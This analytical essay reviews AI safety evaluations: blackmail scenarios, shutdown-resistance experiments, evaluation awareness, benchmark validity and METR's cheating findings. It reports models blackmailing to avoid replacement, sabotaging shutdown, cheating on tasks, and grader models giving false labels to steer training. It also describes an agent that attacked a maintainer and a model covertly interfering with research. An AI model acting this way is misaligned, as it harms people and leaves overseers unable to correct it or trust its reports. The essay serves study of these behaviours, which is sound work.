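| Model | Conflicting goal and threat | Threat only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
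| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |

The last column shows that learning about the affair was not enough to produce blackmail. GPT-4.1 blackmailed only when it had an assigned goal to protect, whereas Opus 4 did so in response to the threat alone. Anthropic could not tell how much this was due to a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the set-up. Instructing Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

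In another version, Opus 4 received a notice that it was either in an evaluation or in real use and should first consider which. Out of 500 runs, it wrote that the situation was real in 107 and a test in 324. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it called the situation real and 6.5% of those where it called it a test.

Anthropic suggests that more realistic scenarios might therefore produce more blackmail. That may be true, but the experiment can't establish it, because the model's stated beliefs weren't randomly assigned. A run already heading toward blackmail may have been more likely to include the statement that the situation was real. The notice itself also seems to have changed the behavior. Even if Opus 4 had blackmailed in every run where it didn't commit to an answer, the overall rate would have been only about 30%, far below its rate in either version without the notice.

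### The charge that the scenarios are contrived

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares such research with attempts to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herb Terrace had high hopes for the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky until close study of the recordings showed that Nim's trainers had been unconsciously prompting his signs. Summerfield's team, at the UK AI Security Institute, worries that researchers looking for "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, may also be prompting the behavior they find.

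Critics object that the blackmail scenario put Alex, the AI system in the test, under strong pressure and closed off other ways for it to protect its goal. The scenario shows that models can blackmail someone, but it is weak evidence of how often they would do so in a less contrived situation.

Anthropic described these features openly. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors held the same views. Anthropic also repeatedly revised the prompts to make two of its own models, Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.6, misbehave more often. The 96% rate therefore has the same problem as a score on items filtered with an adversary model. But most other models also failed, even though nobody had tuned the prompts to them, so the weakness isn't unique to Claude.

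Summerfield and colleagues also complain that many studies lack proper controls. They imagine a model that is told to recommend one dessert but has information that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between the two, yet many scheming tests have the same structure with a more menacing story. The dessert version would make a good control, because if a model wavers as often over desserts as over its own shutdown, the threat to its existence isn't causing the behavior. Still, a model that wavers when an operator needs to stop it is a problem, whatever the reason.

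They also compare the model to an actor, who can play a gangster without being inclined to crime. This is a good reason not to infer hidden desires from the blackmail. It is less reassuring about deployment, because a company that uses an AI email agent also gives it a role, and the company's safety depends on what the model does in that role.

The main defense of stress tests is that they are meant to show whether a model ever blackmails anyone, not how often. The criticism applies to anyone who quotes 96% as the model's general tendency to blackmail people. Anthropic did not do this, and reported that it knew of no such behavior in real use.

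In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Zvi quotes an outside tester, Wyatt Walls, whose results suggested that the self-preservation depended on one line of the system prompt, about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. Walls says the line was an obvious hint and so weakens the evidence for a general drive to survive. But Walls also finds it worrying that one line can have such an effect, because businesses will write careless prompts too.

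### Shutdown in the middle of a task

A second dispute shows more clearly what rewording a test can establish. *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes experiments at Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, in which a model working through easy mathematics problems received a message that its computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs so that it could finish.

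With "allow yourself to be shut down" added to the prompt, three OpenAI models still resisted in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. Critics objected that the instructions conflicted, since a model that shuts down can't finish its task. The team then told the models to accept shutdown even if the task was incomplete, and codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs.

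Further changes had confusing results. Asking the models to let "the machine" shut down, instead of "yourself", reduced resistance only in o3. Warning a model that it would never run again increased resistance in every model tested. This suggests a concern with survival, but Schlatter and colleagues thought the models had probably recognized this version as fiction. Moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt also increased resistance, although OpenAI trains its models to prioritize developers' instructions over users'.

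Rajamanoharan and Nanda reanalyzed the behavior in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), running Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions of a similar test. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately took the action that would trigger the shutdown, so even looking around first counted as a failure.

| What the model was told | Runs with immediate compliance |
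|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence against a survival drive. A model that wanted to survive should have resisted more when it learned that it would be wiped and replaced, and it should have kept resisting after it finished the mathematics. Each of these versions produced no failures in 1,000 runs, so its true failure rate is probably below 0.3%. The clarified instructions also removed all resistance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs each.

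When Gemini didn't comply, its written reasoning was about finishing the task or saving its progress. In the version with a simple warning, 89% of the non-compliant runs included reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. In the discussion of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one of the researchers compares this to an escape room, where a player told that picking up a key will end the game may think the announcement is part of the puzzle.

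Others have confirmed that the behavior is sensitive to wording. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* reports that o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with one of Palisade's prompts and in none with a prompt modeled on Google DeepMind's. A commenter on Palisade's post rewrote the task so that accepting shutdown counted as success. Three models, one of them tested at two reasoning settings, then avoided shutdown in 1 of 400 runs, and in 4 of 400 when the prompt also warned that they would never run again.

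Palisade later tested thirteen models and found one, Grok 4, whose resistance to shutdown fell much less when it was told to comply. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs without an instruction to comply. With one, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Clarifying that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%, and adding that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered it to 2%.

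Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own set-up and found them less effective than their own prompts. Thorstad points out that the Google DeepMind version also told models how to shut down. Grok 4 wasn't among the three models in that study, so its remaining 2% could be due to confusion about the procedure or to something else.

In the same discussion, a commenter argues that removing the behavior with a better instruction doesn't remove its cause. On this view, the model still works out that shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal, but gives more weight to an explicit order. Developers can't write an order against every harmful shortcut, so the same reasoning could produce others. One of the researchers replies that a model pursuing a task the user has just set is much less dangerous than one with lasting goals of its own, because the user can also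 set limits in the prompt.

The experiments support the researcher on the narrower question, because they are good evidence that an operator can't rely on a sensible, ordinary instruction to stop a model. They are poor evidence that these models value survival for its own sake. Another commenter imagines someone who is told to take a quiz, and to let go of the pen if anybody comes to take it. It would be strange for that person to hide the pen. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that unclear instructions could lead to real harm, which they call "accident risk" to distinguish it from a model pursuing its own agenda.

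### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model said too often that it was in a test.

However, what a model says is an unreliable guide to whether it recognizes a test. Heidari's team searched six open models for a pattern of internal activity that separated test prompts from ordinary conversations. When the team used this pattern to pick the test prompt from a pair containing one of each kind, it was right more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness of being tested, and the internal pattern hardly predicted which answers contained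 such a sign. Forcing the pattern toward "test" did make the models mention testing more often.

The pattern might partly reflect differences in subject and style between test questions and ordinary conversations. Summerfield and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier study, in which models sorted test transcripts from real ones. A model that can do this may still be unable to tell when it is being tested, just as a program that can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones may be unable to tell whether its own computer is indoors.

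Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about testing from a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which similar changes had at most small effects on open models. Both are better evidence than Anthropic's comparison of real and test runs because the researchers controlled what the reasoning contained. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a possible explanation for the conflict, that a model may be able to recognize a test without being able to act on that recognition.

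Suspecting a test might even make a model behave worse. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that models sometimes misbehave in tests to give researchers the interesting result they seem to want. When the researchers told models that they were in real use and asked them to judge the situation, the models still called it a test 15% to 55% of the time. Text in the style of an AI researcher made that answer more common. Baek and colleagues argue that a model hiding bad goals should behave well whenever it suspects a test, so misbehavior despite suspicion suggests the model is trying to please. They acknowledge that this argument assumes a scheming model always acts on its suspicions.

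More recently, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) staged a research project that the model had reason to object to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned that it might be in a test (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%). With so few runs, this small difference also leaves open whether the model interferes more or less often when it mentions a possible test.

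More realistic tests would reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a way to find out which part of a test makes a model suspicious. The institute took coding tasks from its own staff's use of Claude and ran them in the same harness as its sabotage scenarios. If a model finds even the ordinary tasks suspicious, the harness needs to be improved. If it suspects only the sabotage scenarios, the cause is the task itself. That suspicion may be unavoidable, because some dangers arise only in high-stakes work that companies probably don't yet give to models.

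A clear difference in behavior between runs where the model suspects a test and runs where it doesn't would not show why the behavior differs. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may respond to the marks of a test by accident, as a student who has practiced only on old exams might, or because behaving differently serves some purpose. Both can produce the same behavior within the test.

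### Safety scores that track something else

Many safety tests are sets of questions rather than staged scenarios, and some of these, like the bias test BBQ, mostly measure general ability. One BBQ question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. It is meant to detect prejudice about age, but the model also has to keep track of which person is which.

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) analyzed the answers of 100 open models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, using a method that extends item response theory to several abilities at once. The method was not given the benchmarks' purposes, and it found two main dimensions, which the researchers identified as general reasoning and safety. They then calculated the correlation between each benchmark's scores and each dimension, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. BBQ's correlation was 0.85 with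 general reasoning and −0.06 with safety.

A low BBQ score is therefore weak evidence that a model is prejudiced. The model could still be prejudiced, because a poor reasoner might fall back on stereotypes whenever it gets confused. To help separate prejudice from confusion, evaluators can check whether the model's wrong answers favor the stereotype more often than they contradict it.

WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge, and in this analysis a model earned a better safety score by refusing to answer or by not knowing the answer. Safety scores fell as general reasoning improved, with a correlation of −0.89. A model can therefore score as less safe after learning more science, even if its willingness to help an attacker hasn't changed. The lower score may be right as a measure of dangerous capability, but it is wrong as a measure of propensity.

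The analysis covers only models released by March 2025, and a different mix of benchmarks might produce different dimensions. Ai2 also found that tests of whether models comply with harmful requests mostly followed the safety dimension. The problem affects particular tests, and sometimes only some of a test's questions.

### Runs in which a model cheats

A model can also pass a test by breaking its rules. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

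The estimate depends almost entirely on how the cheating is scored:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if those runs are dropped and 70% if cheating counts as success. Dropping the runs is fair only if the model, without cheating, would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, 40% is too high. Counting every cheat as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried.

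METR's usual rule is the right one for measuring how often the model delivers honest work. For measuring what the model could do, it is better to fix the loophole, state the task's rule plainly and run the task again. METR believes prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often models cheat, and it doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Dropping the runs left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer.

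METR concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The cheating is also a result, because it shows a propensity to break rules. METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse tendencies too. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. That reasoning is sound for a single result, but it needs a limit, because no test can lower concern if good and bad behavior both raise it. Access to a model's internal workings and training history, which METR says a traditional test before release can't provide, would help distinguish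 a well-behaved model from one that is better at hiding its misbehavior.

### What makes a staged failure persuasive

These cases suggest four checks. The first is whether the instructions were clear, since a model's wrong guess about which of two orders matters more is weak evidence of bad intent. The second is whether the model had an acceptable way out, such as refusing, asking a person or stopping. The blackmail scenario was designed to have none. The third is whether the failure persists when the evaluator rewords the prompt without changing the stakes. The fourth is whether the behavior could plausibly lead to harm in real use.

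An experiment by Lynch and colleagues comes close to applying all four. Developers often use one model to grade another's behavior. The researchers gave grader models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help with mass surveillance. The graders had to label each transcript by whether Claude had followed the instruction, and the correct label was "non-compliant". In the prompt, the researchers told the graders that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to behave that way.

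Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4%. When the prompt instead said that the "compliant" label would be used to discourage behavior, the rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. The transcripts were the same, so the stated consequence of the label must have influenced the answers.

Under the original question, a grader might think that an ethical refusal complies with a higher rule, so the researchers added a definition that counted any refusal as non-compliant, whatever its motive. Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 6.7%, and those of the other Claude graders fell to between 6.7% and 23.3%. Many of the remaining responses contained no valid label, mostly because the model declined to give one, which was honest.

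In a separate version with the original question, graders could formally decline instead of giving a label they objected to. Most Claude responses declined, but Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of attempts and Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7%. Reversing the consequence lowered the rate to at most 3.3%, so carelessness doesn't explain most of these errors.

False labels would directly corrupt the training or monitoring that relied on them, so this result is stronger evidence of a real problem than the blackmail rates, even though mislabeling is far less dramatic. Other companies' models gave the wrong label much less often, but this isn't a fair ranking of developers, because the researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models often defend and didn't search equally hard for topics that might sway the other models.

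### Should an unrealistic failure count?

One argument for counting a staged failure against an AI system is that real use is often unrealistic too. *AIs will be used in “unhinged” configurations* points to common prompting tricks, odd choices in the software around a model, and bugs, all of which can put a model in situations as strange as a staged test. Lynch and colleagues also describe a real incident that came close to the staged ones. A volunteer maintainer rejected an autonomous agent's proposed change to a software library, and the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed.

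A failure on a constructed test matters more when a model is widely used, because even rare situations are then likely to come up. If companies give AI agents 100 million tasks, one task in a million resembles the test, and the model fails half of those, there will be 50 failures. It would be better to find the problem in a test than to wait for the first of these failures, especially if the harm were irreversible.

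A scenario that depends on a chain of coincidences may have no counterpart in real use, in which case even a high failure rate predicts almost no real failures. Thorstad observes that the shutdown experiments involved no significant harm, so they can't show that models would resist shutdown when resistance would be catastrophic. A false alarm can also do harm if it leads developers to fix the wrong thing. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* gives the example of a model that weakens the code meant to monitor it. The right response depends on whether the model was confused, thought it had been told to do this, or meant to escape oversight.

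A failure in an unrealistic test should count as a reason to investigate, but not as an estimate of risk until someone has checked how often similar situations arise. Passing the same test later doesn't prove that the underlying problem is fixed. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, but later models could do well on them because they are less inclined to blackmail people or because they recognize a famous story. New scenarios with the same choice and a different plot would help distinguish these explanations.
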